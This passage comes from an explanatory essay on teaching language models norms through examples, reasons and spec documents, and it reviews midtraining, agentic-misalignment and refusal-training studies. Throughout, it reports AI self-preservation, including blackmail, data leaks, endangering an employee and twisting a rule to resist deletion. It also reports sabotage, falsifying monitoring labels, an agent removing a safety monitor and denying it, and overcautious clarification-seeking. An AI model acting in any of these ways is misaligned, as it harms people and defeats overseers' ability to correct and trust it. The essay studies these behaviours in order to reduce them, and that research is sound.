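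Bansal and colleagues expected exploring rare situations in simulation to be the key to further progress, perhaps with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Driving researchers still use imitation. The 2025 paper *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* treats the other cars on the road as demonstrators too, and it cites a 2023 method by Bronstein and colleagues that adds synthetic experience. Other cars can make the demonstrations more varied, but they also rarely crash, so the demonstrations still include few crashes.

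### When nobody says what was wrong

A learner that acts among other people or agents can get negative examples from their reactions. In NormGym, a red X showed exactly when someone had broken the norm. In the debates that Wynn and colleagues studied, the other participants replied "No response," so the newcomer could tell something was wrong with its message but not what. The researchers chose this sanction because people often enforce norms through silence or exclusion, and online communities often remove a post without explaining why.

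A refused message can differ from an acceptable one in dozens of ways, and then it narrows down the norm very little, as in the last row of the hat table. One version of the newcomer compared its own refused messages with accepted ones from the community to find what was missing. Versions that paid attention to sanctions copied somewhat fewer of the other agents' quirks, but still copied many. In one debate, the community required a star symbol, but the version that compared messages concluded that every message had to contain the made-up word "velmish", which was a quirk. Another version, which tried to infer what each agent believed about the norm, correctly identified a required lightning bolt but also listed a star, the word "side" and "velmish" as requirements.

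Even when no quirks interfered, the newcomer learned some norms very well by comparing refused and accepted messages, but never followed others. The version that did best on average followed the norm about 61% of the time. It edited each message to resemble the community's conversations, without trying to state the norm. Across all versions, newcomers followed a norm of including a check mark 79% of the time, but a norm of using the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. A missing check mark is easy to spot by comparing messages, but a message that says "true" three times looks much like one that says it twice.

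Compliance can also hide a mistake. A newcomer that believes the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" are all required will put all four in every message. The others reply because of the bolt, but their replies seem to confirm the whole list. The newcomer then gets no more refusals, and so no evidence that the other three items are unnecessary.

The newcomer could get that evidence by making its own near misses. If it left out the star and "velmish" and the others still replied, neither would be required. It could then leave out "side" to see whether that was required. If only one of the four items is required, two tests like these are always enough to find it. Wynn and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems should work out whether a message would still have been refused without a particular feature. In a debate, the newcomer loses only a round of help if a test fails.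 But a trainee surgeon can't skip a safety check to see whether anyone objects, so someone has to explain what the check is for.

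## Two models that learn different values from the same examples

A developer can explain to a language model what a set of examples is for before training the model on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different reasons for the same preferences, then trained both on identical examples. The copies then made different choices about things the examples never mentioned.

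Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge quantity of general text, and fine-tuning on example conversations then turns it into an assistant. Some developers also write a model spec, a document that describes how the assistant should behave. Model spec midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The developer generates thousands of documents that discuss the spec, such as memos, blog posts and case studies, and trains the model to predict them.

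### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

The examples were 5,129 short exchanges in which an assistant states a preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese, without giving a reason. Someone with these preferences might like things that are cheap and easy to find, favor American products, or just like mild cheese.

Li and colleagues wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to loyalty to America. For each spec, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about it. The documents describe an assistant also called Llama. The American set, published as *Model Spec Midtraining - Pro-America vs Pro-Affordability*, contains 6,400 documents, including product reviews, audit reports and a podcast transcript. About 1,600 are about what makes a cheese American, and 1,400 set out a "core nationalistic philosophy".

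The researchers then trained both copies on the same cheese examples. In questions about art, transportation and fashion, the copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items. The copy with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, the researchers trained models on the documents and general instructions without the cheese examples. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the examples contributed to the effect. The researchers repeated the training four times.

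Affordability and patriotism predict the same answers about these cheeses, so the examples can't change the odds between them. If the documents make affordability 50 times as likely as patriotism to be the reason, it will still be 50 times as likely after all 5,129 examples. By this reasoning, a learner that fully believed the documents would gain little from the examples, but these models gained a good deal. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns what its values are and why from the documents, and learns to act on them from the examples.

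According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the research, the documents also had to explain the preference as a result of the value. Presenting the two together wasn't enough. Similarly, a boy may know that his father is respectful and see him take off his hat without realizing that his father does so out of respect.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could with six models. Documents full of patriotism might make a model more patriotic whatever examples follow, so they tested whether the documents also changed what the model learned from the examples. They measured how far the documents shifted models trained on the cheese examples, then subtracted the shift in models that weren't trained on them.

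Suppose the documents raise the share of pro-American answers from 45% to 70% in models with the examples, and from 40% to 60% in models without them. The shifts are 25 and 20 points, so only 5 points of the larger shift come from the documents changing what models learn from the examples.

Of the twelve such differences across six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been zero. In the Llama model, the difference was 16 points for American values but slightly below zero for affordability. In Mistral-Nemo, it was 20 points for affordability and one point for American values. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They ran each version only once and did not have all of the original data and scoring code, so their results are rough too. Still, the clear split between the two original copies seems to depend a lot on the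 model.

### An email agent that may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent does something unethical to preserve itself or protect its goals. Anthropic had earlier tested 16 models in made-up scenarios designed to elicit this behavior. According to its summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), systems from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do things like blackmail or corporate espionage.

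In Li and colleagues' test, the model handles a company's email. Partway through a long task, it discovers that it may soon be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Behaving well means accepting replacement. The training examples were much simpler. Each was a single question and answer on a subject such as whether the model fears being shut down, whereas nobody raises the subject in the test.

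The spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The experiment used two models that other developers had already trained as assistants. The table gives the average rate of harmful behavior.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
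|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

In these examples, the assistant reasons about the spec before it answers. The documents alone did far worse than the documents and examples combined. But on both models, documents followed by examples without reasoning did better than examples with reasoning but no documents.

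The models' reasoning in the test also changed. The Decoder reports that models without the documents often excused harm by citing urgency or their own survival, or by playing down the consequences. Models with the documents were more likely to recognize a bias toward self-preservation and to respect human oversight.

Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got similar figures, with 3% and 11% for the combined training. They also repeated the fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B and measured 6% with the documents and 44% without them, so the result for that model looks reliable.

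The advantage on Qwen3-32B is less certain. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) retrained it on the examples alone in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, and their version did harm in only about 2% to 3% of runs. The released model fine-tuned only on the examples did harm in about 10%. Both figures count only two kinds of harm, leaking data and actions that could kill an employee, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. But the gap between them suggests that small differences in fine-tuning can matter as much as the documents do.

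In a direct comparison of the two released versions of Qwen3-32B, the version with the documents never leaked data, while the version without them did so in 20% of runs. But the version with the documents endangered an employee's life more often, in 8.7% of runs compared with 4.7%, a difference that could just about be due to chance.

Both versions also became worse at difficult science questions. Qwen3-32B originally answered about 70% correctly, compared with 46% after the examples alone and 57% after the documents and examples. The trained models often never reached a final answer. De la Fuente and Conmy largely avoided this loss by mixing in ordinary responses from Qwen3-32B itself. With this mixture and no documents, accuracy was 69% and the rate of harm was 4%.

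The email test may also resemble the documents more closely than it does the examples. The published collection, *msm-qwen-philosophy-spec*, includes a mock report on a safety test that tries to get the model to act on its own in an emergency. A description of how the model behaved in such a test is close to a demonstration. The email test also covers only one kind of misconduct. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which newer models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. A low score on the email test is weak evidence about whether a model would do any of these things.

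### What 41 million tokens replace

Li and colleagues next varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models trained on the documents did better than those that weren't, however many examples were used. On Qwen2.5-32B, they needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar result. On Qwen3-32B, they needed about 60 times fewer when the examples left out the reasoning and 10 times fewer when they included it.

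With enough examples that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions came close to zero harm, so the test could no longer show whether one was better. A harder test might still reveal a difference.

The method needs fewer examples but not necessarily less text. The documents total 41 million tokens, or roughly 300 books. That is about 510 tokens, or most of a page, for each of the 80,000 examples in the largest set, so the documents may well be as long as that set. In the cheese experiment, the shortest of the American documents has about 2,400 characters, so the whole set must use more than 15 million characters to explain a preference that each example states in a line.

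Most of this text is repetition. The reason for liking cream cheese fits in one sentence. The researchers only had to write the specs, since language models can expand them into documents. The father in church would also need only one sentence, because his son already understands respect and believes what he is told. But a point seems to affect a language model's behavior only after training repeats it thousands of times, in many settings.

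So the missing information is easy to supply if the developer already knows the reason and can state it, but that isn't always the case. To write documents about how surgeons decide whether to operate, someone would first have to interview surgeons, and the documents would contain only the reasons the surgeons could put into words.

Writing good documents is also difficult. A team at Google DeepMind that adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash in 2026 worked for many weeks without a positive result, and often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions of the model could list the intended values when asked, but didn't reliably act on them in conversation. The documents eventually helped on most of the team's four safety tests.

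The team also had trouble with examples. It trained a model on conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification of a vague request. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they implied that asking was always the right response.

### Bare rules, reasons and more rules

A developer with room for a longer spec can either explain the rules or add more of them. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained the values and reasons behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for all three.

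Both longer specs led to less harm in the email test than the bare rules did. The researchers also counted how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In an example from The Decoder, a model argued that its own deletion was irreversible, so a rule against irreversible actions required it to prevent the deletion.

| Spec | Rules twisted, Qwen2.5-32B | Rules twisted, Qwen3-32B |
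|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Hart's argument about vehicles in the park suggests why subrules helped less. Subrules also use general words, so a model can stretch their meaning in the same way. Reasons are harder to stretch. For example, if a model has learned that the rule against irreversible actions is there to keep people in control, it can't easily cite the rule as grounds for resisting them.

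Reasons beat subrules by 10 points on one model but by only 2 on the other, and both comparisons involve the same temptation. Reasons may be most useful where a model has something to gain from misreading a rule. They would help less with a rule whose details don't follow from its purpose, such as a drug's maximum dose, which a nurse has to look up even if she understands why there is a limit.

The spec with reasons also kept all five rules, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could leave the rules out. The Decoder reports that specific guidance worked better than a general principle such as behaving like an ethical human.

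### When a few examples contradict the documents

Real training data contains mistakes, and Baines and colleagues tested how many would undo the effect of training a model on documents about an aim. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a Charter by choosing qualified crews who have had less work, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about one of these aims. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice.

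When the aims later conflicted, the model followed the one in its documents about nine times in ten, whichever aim that was. This repeats the cheese result in a larger model and with a clearer measure. The documents made no difference to another model, which had four billion parameters.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant followed the other aim. The model with the Charter documents followed the Charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%. The model with the profit documents chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. Each model had trained on 190 million tokens of documents, counting repeats.

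The 164 examples could have this effect because the other 8,028 fit both aims and so don't count against them. If each of the 164 favored the other aim by 1.1 to 1, together they would favor it by about 6 million to 1. A learner that weighed the evidence properly could also have dropped the documents' explanation. This is a problem for developers, because a few careless examples have the same effect as a real change of purpose.

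An interview might not reveal the change. The model with the Charter documents still described the Charter and endorsed it about as often as before, even though it now usually chose profit.

The documents gave more protection in the email test. When Baines and colleagues reversed the behavior in 2% of the examples, Qwen2.5-32B did harm 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. When they reversed 20%, the model with the documents returned to 67%, about its original rate. Qwen3-32B changed more slowly and reached its original rate only when 80% of the examples were reversed.

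Li and colleagues ran a similar test and found the documents more protective than this. But their curve started at about 50% harm with no reversed examples, which left it little room to rise. Their main result for the same training was 5%.

Later training can also weaken the behavior, even when it doesn't contradict it. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training the two released versions of Qwen3-32B on ordinary, unrelated requests. At its worst point, the version trained with only the examples had lost 88% of its improvement on the email test, while the version trained with the documents had lost 39%. They ran this once for each version, but the difference is large.

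### Rules that appear only in the documents

If documents can fill the gaps in a set of examples, a model should follow a rule it has read about but never seen in an example. Baines and colleagues left two of the Charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 19% of the time without the documents and 53% of the time with the documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%. Both models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

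Even this modest benefit depended partly on examples. Many of the documents included a worked case showing which crew to choose under the Charter. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models.

A second experiment used an invented programming language called Python 4. After reading about it, GLM-4.5-Air applied four of the language's rules in 75% of test problems designed to require them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples that demonstrated four other rules. Its use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, but its use of the first four fell to 50%.

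Baines and colleagues found this surprising and did not establish the cause. The model may have treated the absence of a rule from the examples as evidence that programmers don't use it. If so, the examples taught the model not to apply those four rules.

The effect of the Charter documents also depends on the fine-tuning method. In another version of the crew experiment, the documents raised Charter-following by 34 points when the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

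OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an earlier attempt with a related method. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fiction, news articles and other texts in which AI systems behave either well or badly. After the model was trained further in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two kinds of text made no clear difference to its behavior as an agent. But these texts did not explain a spec, and the researchers deliberately left out safety training. They were therefore testing documents without matching examples, and in Li and colleagues' email test, documents alone worked far less well than documents and examples together.

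Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. A developer can also put the reasons in the examples themselves instead of in separate documents, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did in *Teaching Claude Why*.

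## Training a language model on refusals, with and without reasons

Developers put reasons into training examples before anyone had measured whether the reasons helped. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of good answers, most of them from online forums and a how-to site. Only 13 examples dealt with harmful or abusive requests, and in each the assistant refused some or all of the request and explained why.

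Other developers at the time used far more examples, often along with human ratings of the model's answers. Even so, people rated LIMA's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that examples mostly teach it a style and format for responding to users. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Consistent with this, they found that adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45% to 76%.

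A model has to recognize when to refuse, as well as learn the style of a refusal. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten that were malicious. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but did worse when the harmful intent was only implied. In one test, a user complained about a neighbor's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural." LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and explained how to give it.

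LIMA may have learned from the 13 refusals what a refusal looks like, but not how to spot a harmful request that resembles ordinary pet advice. Zhou and colleagues report no results for a model trained without those refusals, so some of the 24 safe answers may be due to pretraining. Ten malicious requests are also too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

Some developers have since added written rules to training. *STAR-1* (2025), which presents 1,000 safety examples, describes an OpenAI method that trains models to reason through written safety policies before answering.

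### Ten thousand correct refusals

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in the agentic misalignment test, where Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had been ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using software tools to act on its own. Chat examples can teach a model to refuse a user's harmful request, but in the test nobody asks the model to blackmail anyone.

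The researchers suspected that when a situation is unlike the training examples, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about treacherous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

They first tried training on scenarios similar to the test scenarios. Each training scenario gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They collected Claude's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The table gives the average misconduct rate across the three test scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

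| Examples used in training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in scenarios like the test (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar, but with the model explaining its values | About 3% |
| A larger set with explanations (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

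The first set probably helped so little partly because the examples came from Claude itself. If the training scenarios were about as tempting as the test, Claude would have behaved well in nearly four out of five of them anyway, so the examples would mostly have repeated what it already did.

Some of the responses also ignored the opportunity to misbehave. If an assistant finishes its assigned work and never mentions that it could have sabotaged a rival, a learner can't tell whether it rejected sabotage or never considered it. Similarly, the boy in church couldn't tell whether his father had decided against burning the hymn books or, as was the case, had never thought of it.

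To get responses with more reasoning, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without being told to.

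Both kinds of response could end in the same refusal. In one of the original responses, an assistant that assesses damage to ships declined to sabotage its rival, saying briefly that this would compromise its integrity. In one of the new responses, an assistant facing an unfair performance comparison explained that altering the data would be falsification, and planned to finish its urgent work and raise its objection through proper channels. The original responses therefore contained some reasons, but fewer than the new ones.

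The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in every set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

They also put an instruction to stop at nothing before the well-behaved responses during training, which reduced misconduct further. As with the walkers and the flower bed, good behavior is stronger evidence of a prohibition when the demonstrator has more reason to break it.

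### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the most efficient training set, the user rather than Claude faced the temptation. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice.

In one example, a security expert for a power grid described increasingly fast cyberattacks. Staff had to approve any defensive action that might affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. The expert asked how far to raise the limit. Claude would not pick a number because it thought the people responsible for the grid should decide. It suggested finding out what had gone wrong in the earlier incident and looking for ways to speed up approval.

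Claude had no job to lose in this conversation and no tools to act with. Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct in the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with explanations.

The advice drew on the constitution, Anthropic's model spec for Claude. Claude used sections of the constitution to invent dilemmas, then drafted and improved the user's message. It was instructed to follow the constitution when answering. It then compared its answer with the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

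The misconduct rate was 2% when the researchers skipped improving the user's message, which was not meaningfully different from the full method's result. It was 19%, hardly better than with no training, when they skipped the final rewrite. Instructions to follow the constitution were therefore not enough to produce useful examples on the first attempt. Most of the benefit came from checking each answer against written principles, which people had to supply.

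### Testing a norm away from the examples

A model can do well on a test because it has learned the norm or because it has learned how to behave in situations like those on the test. To find out which, developers need a held-out test with situations unlike those in the training examples.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 kinds of situation, and the developer's test covers three of them. Training on scenarios like those three could reduce the misbehavior measured by the test to zero and leave the other 17 unchanged. The developer would then be unable to see the remaining problem from the test score.

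Kutasov and colleagues found something similar. Training on scenarios close to the test reduced misconduct on that test but did not improve results on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern. After Anthropic trained it on the test-like scenarios, it almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the test-like scenarios.

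Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence, because Anthropic had also trained it on scenarios like those in the test. Later models had no such training, so their scores are more informative. But even a model that misbehaved in 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score over 300 runs.

The advice examples were not completely independent of the test either. Claude generated the dilemmas from a summary of the behavior that worried the researchers, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers also used the same test to compare many versions of their training data. The best of many versions usually looks a little better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. Its good result on the separate audit is therefore stronger evidence than its 1% on the test.

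A test can also stop being held out if a model's pretraining data describes it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models that Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the blackmail results. A model may still recognize a test that its pretraining data didn't describe. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original report on these scenarios, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested.

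So developers have to keep looking for new situations, as Anthropic did for its 2026 case studies of newer models. Anthropic cited a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a software project volunteer who had rejected its code. A model trained to refuse blackmail might or might not also refuse to publish such an attack, which is wrong for much the same reason.

### Reasons in small models

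De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether reasons also help in much smaller and simpler experiments. In the first, they wanted a model with four billion parameters to put a box around its final answer to every question. They trained it on 150 math problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts and technical help.

| Training examples | Boxed answers outside math |
|---|---|
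| Boxed math answers only | 10.3% |
| With "I always put my final answer in" a box at the start | 94.5% |
| With an unrelated sentence about the question being one of a larger set | 62.5% |
| With an unrelated sentence about always making a full effort | 44.5% |

Without the added sentence, the examples fit both a rule only for math and a rule for everything. The size principle favors the rule for math, and the model mostly behaved as if it had learned that one. The word "always" in the added sentence resolved this ambiguity. The sentence stated how far the habit extended but not its purpose, so this part of the experiment shows the value of stating a rule's scope more than the value of giving a reason. De la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that the sentence is only a minimal substitute for reasoning.

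The model seems to have learned to write the sentence and then follow it. When the researchers excluded the boxed answers from training, the model still boxed 97.4% of its answers outside math.

The large effect of the two unrelated sentences is harder to explain, because neither mentions boxes and other irrelevant sentences raised the rate only to between 21% and 25%. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that the sentence about a larger set may encourage the model to treat any question as a problem that needs a formatted answer, but they did not establish this.

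A sentence that widens a rule would be a mistake if the rule had exceptions. In a related test without training, the researchers started the responses of six larger models with a limited rule, such as boxing only math answers. All six boxed more answers in the categories the rule named. They were less consistent about omitting boxes in other categories, and some boxed math answers even when the rule excluded math.

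The second experiment used actual reasons. GPT-4.1 answered questions involving animals by following a short statement that any creature able to suffer deserves some moral consideration. It then rewrote its answers to make this reasoning clearer. For comparison, it also wrote a version with the same recommendations but only practical reasons. For a question about whether to kill a harmless spider, all the versions recommended moving it outside. The reason given in the rewritten answer was that spiders might have experiences that matter morally, while the reason in the practical version was that moving the spider avoided a mess.

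Another small model trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals in new situations than one trained on the practical reasons. It also left the subject out when it wasn't relevant, and answered programming questions normally. The two sets of examples recommended the same actions and differed mainly in their reasons, much like the two explanations for liking cream cheese.

But this result is less surprising because the score measured how much concern an answer expressed, and one model had trained on answers that expressed concern. A more demanding test would use cases where moral and practical reasons lead to different actions, such as choosing a poison for a pest when the cheapest and cleanest one is also the cruelest.

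The third experiment showed that reasons can also strengthen unwanted behavior. It trained a model to argue against being shut down, and the model showed stronger self-preservation in 36 simulated conversations when its training included more explicit reasons for staying in operation. In one conversation, a help-desk assistant kept recommending that a university leave it running, although the user had asked only for a short note about an incident.

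This was the weakest of the three comparisons for testing the effect of reasons. The version meant to have no reasons left out the assistant's personal stake but still included the argument that shutting the assistant down would lose useful knowledge and interrupt work. The experiment therefore compared stronger reasons with weaker ones and can't show what would happen without any.

Training on another model's explanations also made the small model less accurate on difficult science questions. In the animal and shutdown experiments, its accuracy fell from about 73% to between 57% and 60% when GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers. When the small model rewrote them itself, accuracy stayed between 67% and 69%, but the trained behavior was weaker. Mixing in the model's own ordinary responses worked as a remedy for Qwen3-32B, but the timing mattered. In a separate run, de la Fuente and Conmy added those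 responses only after training on the target behavior. Accuracy recovered, but the rate of harm in the email test rose to 41%, about where it had started.

### Better writing and more variety

Anthropic's successful and unsuccessful training sets differed in more than the reasons given. When Claude rewrote an answer to fit the constitution, it may also have made the answer clearer, more detailed or more relevant to the user's problem, and any of these changes could have helped.

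Quality and variety do matter in other settings. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 carefully filtered forum answers, its responses scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale than when they trained it on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Training on varied forum questions also worked better than training on only how-to questions, although the two sources differed in other ways. Increasing the number of forum examples up to 16-fold brought no clear improvement.

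More varied situations can't easily explain the drop from 15% to 3% in Anthropic's experiment, because both training sets used scenarios of the same kind. They also can't explain the difference between 19% and 1% for advice, because leaving out the final rewrite changed the answers but not the questions. Better writing could still explain both results. Researchers could test this by having Claude improve the style and detail of each answer without saying more about its values. Kutasov and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

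The animal experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of reasons. GPT-4.1 kept the recommendations and roughly the same level of detail but replaced the moral reasons. The resulting model showed less concern for animals, so careful writing alone was not enough there. In the boxing experiment, however, a sentence with no relevant content produced much of the effect. A convincing test of reasons therefore needs two comparisons, one with equally good writing and another with added text unrelated to the behavior.

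Variety more plausibly explains why the advice examples worked better than the much larger set of test-like scenarios. Claude generated the advice from many sections of the constitution, and the dilemmas ranged from a copyright dispute to the defense of a power grid. The test-like scenarios were more alike.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helped even when the reasons stayed the same. They took chat exercises in which users made harmful requests, and added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. The users' messages did not change, and the tools did not help answer them. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these exercises reduced misconduct in the test slightly faster than training with the original exercises. The tools may have made the exercises look more like situations where an AI agent acts, making the model more likely to apply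 its training in those situations.

The researchers also used training documents about the constitution, as in model spec midtraining, along with fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The stories narrate a character's thoughts as it decides what to do, which lets a writer include reasons that would sound unnatural in a conversation. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

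Models learned the constitution's contents less reliably from documents rewritten as questions and answers than from the documents themselves. But even after training on documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. A model can therefore know the reasons for a norm without fully treating them as its own. Good examples of the model answering according to the constitution did not eliminate this difference.

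The benefits survived further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm, and the versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others. They caution that good examples and documents can't replace suitable rewards. For instance, if later training rewards a model for cheating on its tasks, they do not expect earlier explanations to prevent it from learning to cheat.

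### OpenAI's revised principles

OpenAI has also put more emphasis on the values behind its rules. In October 2026, it reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

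*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and follow the Spec's principles, and plans to publish the results later. OpenAI did not announce a method or a test result, so its statement describes a goal but gives no evidence that teaching values works better than training on examples. The company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

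The Spec also contains examples, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new ones for being too easy. In these examples, several considerations point to the same answer, so a reader can get the answer right without learning which consideration should take priority when they conflict. The robot's owner had to choose between mud and a detour that was almost as bad to show how much the mud mattered. Similarly, an example can show how to weigh honesty against care only if the two call for different answers.
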